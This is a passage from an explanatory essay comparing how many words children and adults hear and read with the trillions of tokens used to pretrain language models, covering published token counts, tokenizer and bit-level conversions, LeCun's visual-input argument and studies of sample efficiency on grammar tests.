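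That is 6,200 more words after 40 years, or roughly one every two days. In the central estimate, an adult hears and reads about 500 million running words over those 40 years, or some 80,000 for each new word learned. The ratio is rough because the 20-year-olds and the 60-year-olds were different people, and ticking a word may show only that someone has seen it before. The list also left out names, which older people have had more time to learn.

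Like children, adults who hear and read more mostly meet the same words again. By the formula that Brysbaert and colleagues used, the constant reader has met nine times as many words in total as the talker by the age of 20, but only three and a half times as many distinct words (292,000 compared with 84,000). Many of these distinct words are names, misspellings and foreign words.

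## How many tokens language models are trained on, and the size of the gap

Developers who publish their figures now pretrain language models on roughly 6 to 36 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens contain about 77,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13, even with a generous count for the child. Published estimates of the gap range from three to six orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers compare different people with different models.

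### Published counts

Many of the companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also publish a technical report with the number of tokens in pretraining. Two of the counts from 2026 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a model from the American company Arcee AI. The other two come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), which cover two South Korean models.

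Most of the older counts are second-hand. Those for GPT-3 and for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, come from Frank's 2023 article. Those for DBRX and Phi-3 medium come from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), one person's online table of open-weight models, and the one for DeepSeek-V3 comes from a blog post by Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the counts for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives those for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

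| Year | Model | Developer | Tokens in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 0.5 trillion |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | Google DeepMind | about 1 trillion |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 2 trillion |
| 2024 | Phi-3 medium | Microsoft | 4.8 trillion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | up to 9 trillion |
| 2024 | DBRX | Databricks | 12 trillion |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion |
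| 2025 | Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | 6.1 trillion |
| 2025 | SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 11.2 trillion |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion |
| 2026 | A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 8.2 trillion |
| 2026 | Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 12.5 trillion |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 17 trillion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 trillion |

The largest token counts have grown about seventyfold since GPT-3, but not steadily. DeepSeek more than doubled its count between V3 and V4, yet V4-Pro was trained on slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3 was a year earlier. A.X K2 was trained on fewer than DBRX was two years earlier. Small models can be trained on nearly as many tokens as large ones. Llama 3.2 1B has only 1.2 billion parameters but was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, several times as many as GPT-3.

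The totals for SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and A.X K2 include the later stages of pretraining, when developers typically move from general web pages towards better text and more mathematics and code. They exclude training after pretraining. For SmolLM3, that training used 37.5 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the pretraining total, so excluding it barely changes the ratio. Those tokens still contain almost 300 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

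### Models without a published count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many tokens they train their leading models on. The only figure in Frank's article for a model with an undisclosed count is a leaked one from 2023, 3.6 trillion tokens. xAI released Grok-1's parameters in 2024, but *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists its token count as "undisclosed".

Outsiders can estimate how many tokens a model was trained on from the amount of computation used. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run give the total number of arithmetic operations. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Dividing the total by six and by the number of parameters in use therefore gives the number of tokens. Many recent models use only some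 of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so it needs about 78 billion operations per token and 1.3 × 10²⁴ for its 17 trillion tokens.

The weak point in estimating training tokens from computation is the number of parameters in use, which closed developers also keep secret. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, but V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time and V4-Flash only 13 billion. V4-Pro therefore took almost four times as much computation for nearly the same amount of text. An outsider who knew V4-Pro's total computation but assumed it was the size of V4-Flash would estimate that it was trained on 124 trillion tokens.

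Another quick way to estimate a model's training tokens is to multiply its total parameters by 20. Research on Chinchilla found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The rule gives 32 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which is almost exactly right, but only 5.7 trillion for V4-Flash, less than a fifth of the real figure. Developers often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because extra training improves a small model without increasing the computation needed to run it. Arkios, a small English and Nepali model, was trained on 150 tokens per parameter (*Arkios*, 2026).

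Estimates for closed models could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a closed model had been trained on 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as V4-Pro, the gap would grow by half an order of magnitude, which is less than the difference between the amount of language heard in a talkative home and in a quiet one.

### Text collected and text processed

A developer's corpus can be larger or smaller than the number of tokens the model processes in training. Frank's figure for GPT-3, 500 billion tokens, is the size of the corpus. OpenAI drew about 300 billion tokens from it during training, so ratios based on Frank's figure are about 70% too high. Sirovatka and colleagues prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large and used 17 trillion. A.X K2's developers planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens and stopped after 6.4 trillion.

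A model can also process more text than its developers have, because they can repeat text during training. The Arkios team could find only 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text, while the whole training run was 150 billion tokens. They repeated the Nepali text but did not get through their English web pages even once. The team expects a larger model trained on the same Nepali text to improve much more in English than in Nepali.

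Tokens processed are a better match for the human figures than corpus size, because the human figures count running words, including every repetition. The two measures hardly differ for the largest models. DeepSeek describes its V4 corpus as "more than 32T tokens", about as many as each V4 model processed, so there can have been little repetition overall.

A large corpus may also contain less human writing than its size suggests. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data for Trinity Large, used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web pages, such as pages turned into questions and answers. Another trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were computer code. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token mix, about 40% of the mix was machine-written, and much of that reworded what people had already written.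 DeepSeek removed mass-produced machine text from its web data to avoid training on the output of earlier models.

Token counts from different developers are not directly comparable either, because each tokenizer splits text differently. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Motif's developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared, so Motif 3 was trained on more text than DBRX by a wider margin than the table shows. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a similar method, which cut the number of tokens for English text by about 29%. It did not improve their small test models, so they kept an ordinary tokenizer.

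Their measurements also provide a check on the figure of 1.3 tokens per word. On English web text, the five tokenizers they compared averaged 4.6 to 4.8 bytes per token, and nearly every character in English text takes one byte. At Linzen's 5.7 characters per word, including the space, that is about 1.2 tokens per word. Using 1.2 instead of 1.3 would raise every ratio in the next table by 8%.

### The ratios

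At 1.3 tokens per word, 10 trillion tokens are about 7.7 trillion words, and 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words. The table divides these word counts by the human totals from the previous two sections. The conversion treats every token as English prose, though the training data includes a lot of code and text in other languages.

| Person | Words heard and read | GPT-3, 0.5 trillion tokens | A model with 10 trillion tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens |
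|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a quiet home | 6 million | 64,000 | 1.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Five-year-old, middle case | 23 million | 17,000 | 330,000 | 1.1 million |
| 13-year-old, upper limit | 100 million | 3,800 | 77,000 | 250,000 |
| Ordinary 20-year-old | 185 million | 2,100 | 42,000 | 140,000 |
| Keen reader of 20 from a talkative home | 400 million | 960 | 19,000 | 63,000 |
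| Ordinary 60-year-old | 690 million | 560 | 11,000 | 37,000 |
| Reader who never stops, aged 60 | 6.3 billion | 61 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

An ordinary adult who hears and reads 12.6 million words a year would need about 600,000 years to take in 10 trillion tokens, and about two million years for V4-Pro's training data.

The size of the gap depends far more on which person is compared than on which current model. The ratios in any one column differ by a factor of about a thousand from top to bottom, while the largest token count from 2025 and 2026 is only six times the smallest. Even Olmo 3, which has the smallest of these counts, received about 47,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old.

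The quiet home and the constant reader are extreme cases, and the 100 million words for a 13-year-old are an upper bound. In the middle case, a child has heard about 55 million words from adults by age twelve, which would make the ratio 140,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. So for a model of typical size today, the gap is about five orders of magnitude for a child of twelve or thirteen and about four for an ordinary 60-year-old.

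A few years ago, a person could still have read more words in a lifetime than a well-known language model was trained on. Warstadt and colleagues write that BERT's training text of over 3 billion words was well over what a human takes in during a lifetime. An ordinary 60-year-old has taken in less than a quarter as much, but a person who never stopped reading would reach BERT's 3.3 billion words at about age 31.

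### Why published gaps run from three to six orders of magnitude

The choice of model can change an estimate of the gap the most. V4-Pro was trained on 66 times as many tokens as GPT-3, a difference of almost two orders of magnitude. Age can change the estimate by one and a half orders, since in the middle case an ordinary 60-year-old has heard and read 30 times as many words as a five-year-old. Differences between homes can change it by one order, the distance between Frank's upper and lower bounds. Reading four hours a day instead of none changes it by only about half an order by the age of 60, and counting tokens as words changes it by only a tenth of an order.

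In his 2023 article, Frank put the gap for children at "four or five orders of magnitude", which agrees with his inputs. GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens are about 8,000 times the 60 million words that a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. Chinchilla's one trillion tokens are about 170,000 times the 6 million words that a five-year-old in a quiet home has heard. For literate adults, Frank put the gap at three or more orders of magnitude. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained on 1,250 and 2,500 times as many tokens, respectively, as the 400 million words he gave for a literate 20-year-old.

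Frank left the leaked count of 3.6 trillion tokens out of his chart. Compared with the five-year-old in a quiet home, it would have given a ratio of 600,000, closer to six orders of magnitude than five. Two years later, in the talk summary *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes as much as six. The summary does not break this range down, but any model trained on 8 trillion tokens or more reaches the upper end when compared with the quiet-home five-year-old. The lower end fits comparisons with adults, or older models.

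In the first BabyLM report, Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between models and a 13-year-old, who has had 100 million words, at three or four orders of magnitude. This is right for the models of the time, since GPT-3 was trained on about 3,800 times as many words as the child had and Llama 2 on about 15,000 times as many. Warstadt and colleagues also write that models need hundreds of times more language than a person gets in a lifetime. That fits GPT-3, which was trained on 560 times the total of an ordinary 60-year-old, but Llama 2 had already reached 2,200 times.

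A year later, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate to five to six orders of magnitude. That estimate does not follow from the paper's figures, which are "trillions of words" for the models and, as before, a limit of 100 million words for the child. One trillion divided by 100 million is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and even nine trillion words would fall just short of five.

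Mueller and colleagues write that children hear less than 100 million words, so the true ratio is higher than one calculated from 100 million. But even with 55 million words, the middle case at age twelve, two to nine trillion words give a ratio between 36,000 and 160,000, or at most about five orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude above 100 million words would be 100 trillion words, or about 130 trillion tokens, which is more than three and a half times Qwen3's count, the largest in the table. Growth in the models' training data can't explain the change from one report to the next either. Going from three or four orders of magnitude to five or six would take a hundred times as much data, but the increase from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, was about sevenfold.

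Training sets have since reached the lower end of that estimate. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Trinity Large and V4-Pro were all trained on more than 13 trillion tokens, which is five orders of magnitude more language than a 13-year-old has taken in.

Some researchers avoid giving a single ratio. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compares the 10 million to 100 million words a child encounters by adolescence with the "trillions of tokens" used to train language models, and treats the comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude. By his range, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 77,000 to 770,000 times as much language as the child.

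## Whether a heard word and a training token can be compared

The ratios so far treat a word that a child hears and a token that a model reads as equivalent. Words and tokens differ in several ways, some of which widen the gap and some of which narrow it. Most of the corrections are factors of two to ten, too small to close a gap of five orders of magnitude. The child comes out ahead only if the count covers everything she has seen instead of the language she has heard, and the size of her lead then depends on where the measurement is made between the eye and behaviour.

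### Words and tokens

Researchers sometimes divide a token count by a word count without converting them to the same unit. Houghton and colleagues trained small models on 150 million tokens and wrote that this was a little less than half of what a person of college age has experienced, which they put at 350 million words. If their corpus contained the full 100 million words that the BabyLM rules allow, the share measured in words was 29%. Their tokenizer had a vocabulary of 8,192 pieces, so it split words more finely than a commercial one and produced about 1.5 tokens per word.

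Treating words as tokens matters less than errors in the other inputs. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a university website, multiplies 100 words a minute by 12 hours a day for four years and gets 105 million words, which it treats as tokens. Converting them would add about 30%. But the total, which the essay itself calls ludicrously high, is almost six times the 18 million words that a four-year-old has heard in the middle case.

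Other languages shift the ratio a little more. The Spanish recipe sentence that Jurafsky and Martin tested came to about two tokens per word. If tokenizers split all training text that finely, ten trillion tokens would hold 4.8 trillion words instead of 7.7 trillion, and the gap would shrink by a factor of 1.6. The real effect is smaller because most of the text is English.

Bits are easier to compare across languages than words are. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite measurements showing that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second, however fast they talk.

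### Counting in bits

A letter drawn at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, but letters in real English carry far fewer because a reader can guess many of them from what came before. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. At one bit per character, an average written word of 5.7 characters, including its space, carries about 5.7 bits.

The figure for speech is almost the same. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in recorded conversations was, given the words before it. The average was 13.2 bits a second, or 5.3 bits a word at 150 words a minute. The rate per second is a third of the 39 bits in the cross-language measurements because it takes account of context, which makes most words easier to predict. Gestures and surroundings would make them easier still, so the paper treats its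 figure as an upper bound.

Measuring in bits instead of words widens the gap by only about 7%, because a written word and a spoken one carry nearly the same number of bits.

These figures describe somebody who already knows the language. To a listener who knew 40,000 words but nothing about how they go together, each word would carry about 15 bits, and a baby doesn't know the words either. To an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits. Both learners start out unable to predict nearly anything, so correcting for this raises both counts and hardly changes the ratio.

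### Repetition and replay

In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained most models for 3 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. If each pass counts as new text, experiments meant to match a child's exposure can miss it by an order of magnitude.

A model learns less from rereading a page than from reading a new one, so it isn't clear that ten passes over the same text should count as ten times the data. But each pass repeats the text exactly.

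The BabyLM organisers offered the brain's replay of past experience as a parallel, but replay is much less exact. The brain can replay only what it has kept, and people remember conversations in fragments and mostly by their meaning. Few people could repeat even one minute of a conversation from the day before word for word.

Nobody has measured how many times a child's brain goes back over a sentence. A generous assumption is that it repeats every word she hears ten times, matching the ten epochs in the BabyLM rules. That would multiply her word count by ten and narrow the gap by one order of magnitude.

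### Words the child isn't listening to

In pretraining, every token adjusts the model, whatever text it comes from, whereas a child ignores much of the talk around her.

Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that an adult in a crowded room can pick out and follow one conversation, but not two at once. The brain selects the speaker early, before it has divided the sound into words. If toddlers' brains do the same, a girl listening to her brother may process none of the words her parents say to each other nearby, though a LENA recorder would count them all.

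A quarter to a half of the speech an American toddler hears is not addressed to the child, so counting only child-directed speech would widen the gap by a factor of 1.3 to 2. The right correction is probably smaller, since the Tseltal infants show that children learn something from overheard speech.

### What comes with a heard word

A heard word comes with a voice, often a face, and usually a scene. Bazin and colleagues suggest that words from a television may count for less than words from a parent, who gestures, points at things and looks where the child is looking. Houghton and colleagues, and Saldaña Ulloa, warn that comparing human words with a model's tokens may mislead, for similar reasons.

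Part of the extra information is in the sound. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis that puts the slowest intelligible telephone codec at 4,750 bits a second, about 360 times the rate of the words in a conversation. Most of those bits describe the speaker's voice and would teach a child little about language. The same analysis gives about 35 bits a second for speech and 18 for text. If these figures are comparable, the way people say something carries about as much information as the words, and counting it would double the child's total.

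The scene in which a child hears a word can sometimes carry more information than the word itself. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, imagine a child who already has 40,000 concepts and has to find out which of 40,000 words goes with each. One clear lesson, such as a parent holding up a ball and saying "ball", rules out all but one of the concepts for that word and so conveys 15.3 bits. That is almost three times the information the word itself carries for a fluent listener.

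If a child were shown what every word they heard referred to, each word would carry about 20 bits instead of 5, and the gap between the child's language input and a model's training data would shrink by a factor of four. But very few words are taught this way. A parent can't show a child what "the" means by holding something up, and has nothing to point at when saying "we'll go after lunch". Text also has an advantage over speech, because dictionaries and encyclopedias define words, which people seldom do in conversation.

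Replies are harder to quantify, and no estimate of their effect in bits seems to exist. A child who asks "What's that?" gets an answer to something she didn't know, whereas a corpus is fixed before training starts and isn't adjusted to what the model has yet to learn. Experiments, rather than counts, are needed to find out whether replies or scenes make children learn language faster.

### What a model reads that no child hears

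Ten trillion tokens of training data include computer code, mathematics, text in dozens of languages and a lot of text duplicated across pages. Someone could argue that a fair comparison should count only the English prose, because a child growing up in English hears little else.

Developers seldom publish the exact shares of English prose and other material in their training data. If half of the tokens were something other than English prose, leaving them out would halve the gap. If nine tenths were, the gap would shrink by a factor of ten, but the model would still have trained on 770 billion English words, 33,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

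Removing the other languages is fair only if the question is about learning English. A model that can answer in Polish learned that from Polish text, and a child who grows up with two languages divides her waking hours between them. Near-duplicates should be removed from both counts or neither. Rewritten web pages may make up almost a third of the text prepared for Trinity Large, and they add less new material than their length suggests. But speech to children is also extremely repetitive, as when a parent says "put your shoes on" every morning.

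A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed 330,000 times as much language as the middle-case five-year-old, who has heard 23 million words. All three corrections that favour the child can be applied together. The first leaves out nine tenths of the model's text, the second assumes the child replays everything she hears ten times, and the third counts each word she hears as four, because it comes with a lesson worth three more. Together they reduce the ratio by a factor of 400, which still leaves the model ahead by a factor of about 800, even though each correction is far more generous than the evidence supports.

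### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared a model's training text with what a child sees. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he estimated that a large model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached her brain, roughly 50 times as much as the model's text. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and that text alone provides too little information.

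Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains how LeCun reaches 20 megabytes a second. Each eye sends its signals through about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries ten bytes, or 80 bits, a second, which is high. Zheng and Meister calculate that a fibre could carry about 100 bits a second if strong stimuli kept it firing 50 times a second, but they treat this as an upper limit. Xie and Alanwar report measurements from the guinea pig retina which, scaled up to a human eye, give about 10 bits a second for each fibre. At that rate, four years of seeing come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, only seven times the model's text.

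Training sets have also grown. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun now puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is within a factor of 1.5 of the lower estimate of the data the child takes in through the eyes, so on those numbers there is almost no difference to explain.

The other estimates of vision differ just as widely. Zheng and Meister put the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye at 1.6 gigabits a second, 20 times LeCun's rate for the optic nerve. The retina compresses the cones' signal by at least a factor of ten before it reaches the nerve. Measuring at the cones therefore gives a total of about 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes for the four-year-old, while using the guinea pig figure gives less than a hundredth of that.

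LeCun's critics mostly object that much of what the eye takes in is redundant. A child who looks at her bedroom for an hour receives several gigabytes about the same four walls. The host, Lex Fridman, made the related point in the interview that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more useful information than a byte of vision. The word "car" takes up three bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand.

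LeCun answered Fridman that language is only an approximate description of a much richer world. Le also reports LeCun's reply on redundancy, which is that it is an advantage of video, because a system that learns by predicting needs material in which one part can be worked out from another. Nobody could learn anything by predicting random noise. The argument is right that video is useful for learning, but it doesn't justify the byte count, because a moment that a child can predict from the last one gives her few new bits.

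Much of what remains is detail that nobody could predict or would want to predict. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why systems that try to predict video pixel by pixel work badly. They do so because each frame contains too much that the earlier frames don't determine. LeCun's own designs discard this detail and predict only a simplified description of the scene. He also says that learning by prediction has proved much harder with video than with text. On his account, then, a good learner discards a large part of the 10¹⁵ bytes.

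Blind children learn to talk, which is a problem for any argument that rests on the size of the visual stream. A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that these comparisons should include blind and deafblind people. The usual estimates, from the 1980s, are about a million bits a second for touch and a tenth of that for hearing. By those figures, a blind four-year-old has taken in about 8 × 10¹² bytes through these two senses, less than half of LeCun's figure for the model's text. Xie and Alanwar note that people born blind also learn from language what animals look like, and agree with sighted people about most aspects of the animals' appearance except colour.

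The same comment adds that a sighted person should be compared with everything a model was trained on, including images, which LeCun's sum leaves out. This makes no difference for a model trained only on text, but many leading models now accept pictures, and the image data used to train them should count toward their total.

### What people act on

Zheng and Meister estimate from behaviour how many bits a second a person uses to decide what to do, and they get about 10 across very different tasks. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at about one bit each, or about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. Most of the tasks they list fall between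 5 and 50 bits a second.

At 10 bits a second, the total for a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours is 72 megabytes. LeCun's figure for the same hours is about 16 million times as large.

The low figure depends on what counts as information. In the typist example in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. This rule works for an expert whose task is fixed, but less well for a small child, who doesn't yet know which differences matter. A baby has to hear many small differences in sound before she can learn which of them separate words in her language, and an adult's score on a fixed task doesn't measure that learning.

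Zheng and Meister consider the possibility that the brain unconsciously absorbs far more than people can report. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself in response. The kittens saw lines within about 20 degrees of the vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of 180. Learning that restriction perfectly means taking in log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Natural scenes have much the same patterns in every part of the image, so the brain needn't learn them separately for each point. Zheng and Meister concede that some unconscious route could carry more, but say that nobody has made a convincing case for one.

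The kittens are a narrow example, however. Line directions and colour ranges are the simplest things that can be learned by seeing, but a four-year-old can also recognise a dog from behind, half hidden by a sofa. Nobody has counted how many bits that takes, so the amount a child learns by seeing could be anywhere between the two bits and the petabyte.

### What people keep

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information about English a person has stored by adulthood. For each part of the language, they asked how many possibilities a learner must choose between and how many bits it takes to pick the right one.

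| What the speaker knows | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 550,000 | 12 million | 40 million |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 0.8 million | 12.5 million | 41 million |

The total of 12.5 million bits is about 1.5 megabytes, and almost all of it is for the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed 40,000 words and idioms, and treated each meaning as a position in a 300-dimensional space, with about one bit needed for each dimension. The figure for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people guessed which of two words was more common. They were right 77% of the time, about what they would score if they sorted words into four frequency levels, which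 takes two bits per word.

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for grammar is the smallest because they counted only the bits needed to choose each sentence's structure. They took 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the constructions of English, worked out how many ways the words in each could be grouped, and added up the bits needed to pick the right grouping for each.

The estimate implies that a child stores about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. By 18, the ordinary person in the earlier estimates has heard and read about 160 million words, which carry roughly 900 million bits, so she stores about one bit for every 70 she receives. The rest is about everyday matters, not the language itself, so the number of bits in a text is a poor measure of how much information it gives about the language. For example, about 130 words of conversation contain 697 bits, as many as the whole estimate for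 grammar, but nobody learns English grammar from 130 words.

The best guess of 1.5 megabytes depends heavily on the 300 dimensions. *How much information is in a language?*, a blog post about the paper, calls the idea worth pursuing but the assumptions unconvincing, and notes that everything except word meanings would fit in under 62 kilobytes. Mollica and Piantadosi say they left out, among other things, the speaker's sense of which words tend to follow which. Language models train on exactly that, so the 1.5 megabytes can't be treated as the human equivalent of what a model has learned.

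### One child and one model

The table compares the five-year-old in the middle case with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, in each unit. The child has been awake for about 20,000 hours.

| Unit | Five-year-old | Model | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 23 million | 7.7 trillion | Model, by 330,000 times |
| Tokens | 30 million | 10 trillion | Model, by 330,000 times |
| Bits of text | 120 million | 44 trillion | Model, by 360,000 times |
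| Bytes, with vision at LeCun's rate | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, by 70 times |
| Bytes, with vision at the rate scaled from guinea pigs | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, by 9 times |
| Bits, with the child limited to 10 a second | 720 million | 44 trillion | Model, by 60,000 times |

The first three rows agree because words, tokens and bits of text convert into one another at nearly the same rate for both learners, so switching between these units doesn't close the gap. The child comes out ahead in the two rows that count her whole visual stream, but both compare a raw nerve signal with text that people have already condensed. The last row counts everything she could have acted on in five years, including speech, and the words she heard would make up about a sixth of that total.

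Which row to use depends on what is being learned. A child learns vocabulary and grammar mainly from the language around her, with some help from the scene, so the first three rows suit those best. But she learns that a cup pushed off a table will fall by watching and dropping things, while a model learns it from descriptions, so a word count leaves out nearly all of her evidence.

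## What sample efficiency means for a child and a model

A learner's sample efficiency is the amount of data it needs to reach a stated level on a stated task from a stated starting point. If n(s, T) is the number of words a learner has to take in before it first reaches level s on task T, the comparison between a model and a person is the ratio

n_model(s, T) / n_human(s, T).

A ratio of 1,000 means the model needs a thousand times as many words as the person to become equally good at that task.

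The data gap compares the total number of words each learner receives, while sample efficiency compares the number each needs to reach the same level. A 13-year-old has heard at most 100 million words, and ten trillion tokens contain 77,000 times that number. This ratio matches the one for sample efficiency only if both learners finish at the same level and neither reached it earlier. Suppose a model matches a 13-year-old's grammar after its first billion words and then trains on another 7.7 trillion. The ratio of the totals is about 77,000, but the model needed only 10 times as many words as the child to learn the grammar if she needed all of her 100 million, or 43 times as many if she knew it by age five, after 23 million.

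Dividing totals can also make the model look more sample-efficient than it is. If a model never reaches the human level on some task, n_model is larger than its whole training set, so the ratio for that task is larger than the ratio of the totals. But for general knowledge, there is no human figure to divide by, because nobody could learn as many facts in a lifetime as a leading chatbot has.

Where the count of training data starts matters because both learners pick up new things quickly once they know a lot. A four-year-old who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may say it the next day. She needed only a few words if the count starts at the zoo, but about 18 million if it starts at birth. A large model can likewise use an invented word correctly after seeing it once in its prompt (in-context learning), but only after training on trillions of tokens. Most comparisons start the child's count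 at birth and the model's at random parameters, so they leave out whatever evolution built into the child.

### Grammar early, facts late

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared models of the same type trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also included RoBERTa, a BERT-type model from Facebook trained on about 30 billion words.

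The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "the author laughs" and "the author laugh", so chance is 50%. Scores rose most between 1 million and 100 million words of training data. At 100 million, the models were within nine percentage points of human accuracy, and going to 30 billion added only six more. The models learned agreement, as in "the author laughs", almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions in which "who" or "what" belongs to a distant verb took up to 100 million. Even RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, never properly learned some restrictions on quantifiers, such as the one that allows "nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "nobody ate at least two cookies".

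Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read features such as parts of speech from the models' internal activity. They estimated that 90% of the possible improvement came within the first 20 million words.

Models needed much more text to learn factual and commonsense knowledge. On a set of more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, such as where a named person was born, most of the learning curves rose fastest after 100 million words. On a task that requires common sense to tell which noun a pronoun refers to, models barely improved before a billion words. On SuperGLUE, a set of harder comprehension tasks, scores were still climbing at 30 billion words, and Zhang and colleagues expected further gains with 10 to 100 times more text.

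The same kind of model therefore needs tens of millions of words to learn most grammar and billions to learn common sense. A person gets 23 million words by age five and 185 million by age 20. The model can thus learn much of grammar from about as many words as a person gets, but it needs far more to learn common sense.

How much data a model needs depends on the score it has to reach as much as on the task. Models needed 100 million words to score nine points below people on BLiMP. With 30 billion words they were still three points below, so matching people would take more than 300 times as many words as reaching the first score.

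These numbers depend on how the researchers counted repeated text. Zhang and colleagues stopped training each model when it no longer improved on text it had not seen. Google's T5 team instead kept the number of training steps fixed and repeated the smaller corpora. They found that a model trained on about 500 million tokens of distinct text could do as well on similar tasks as one trained on 34 billion. Their model was larger and of a different type, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the T5 result suggests that some of the "billions of words" used in training could be repeats.

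### Three hundred billion tokens for a score of 0.744

Saldaña Ulloa ran BLiMP on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models. The 160-million-parameter version scored 0.484 before training, which is chance, and 0.744 after about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. The best models in the BabyLM challenge score about 0.85 after training on 100 million words. The Pythia model appears to have done much worse with 2,300 times as much text.

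Model size explains most of the difference. Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which trained on the same text, scored 0.805 and 0.824. The best BabyLM models have different designs, and many of their developers repeated the training text several times. The two groups may also have been scored on different tests. The confidence interval for the largest Pythia model is plus or minus 1.7 points, about what 2,000 sentence pairs would give, but the full BLiMP has 67,000. The small model's score rose smoothly during training, so it was probably close to 0.744 before the model had trained on all 300 billion tokens.

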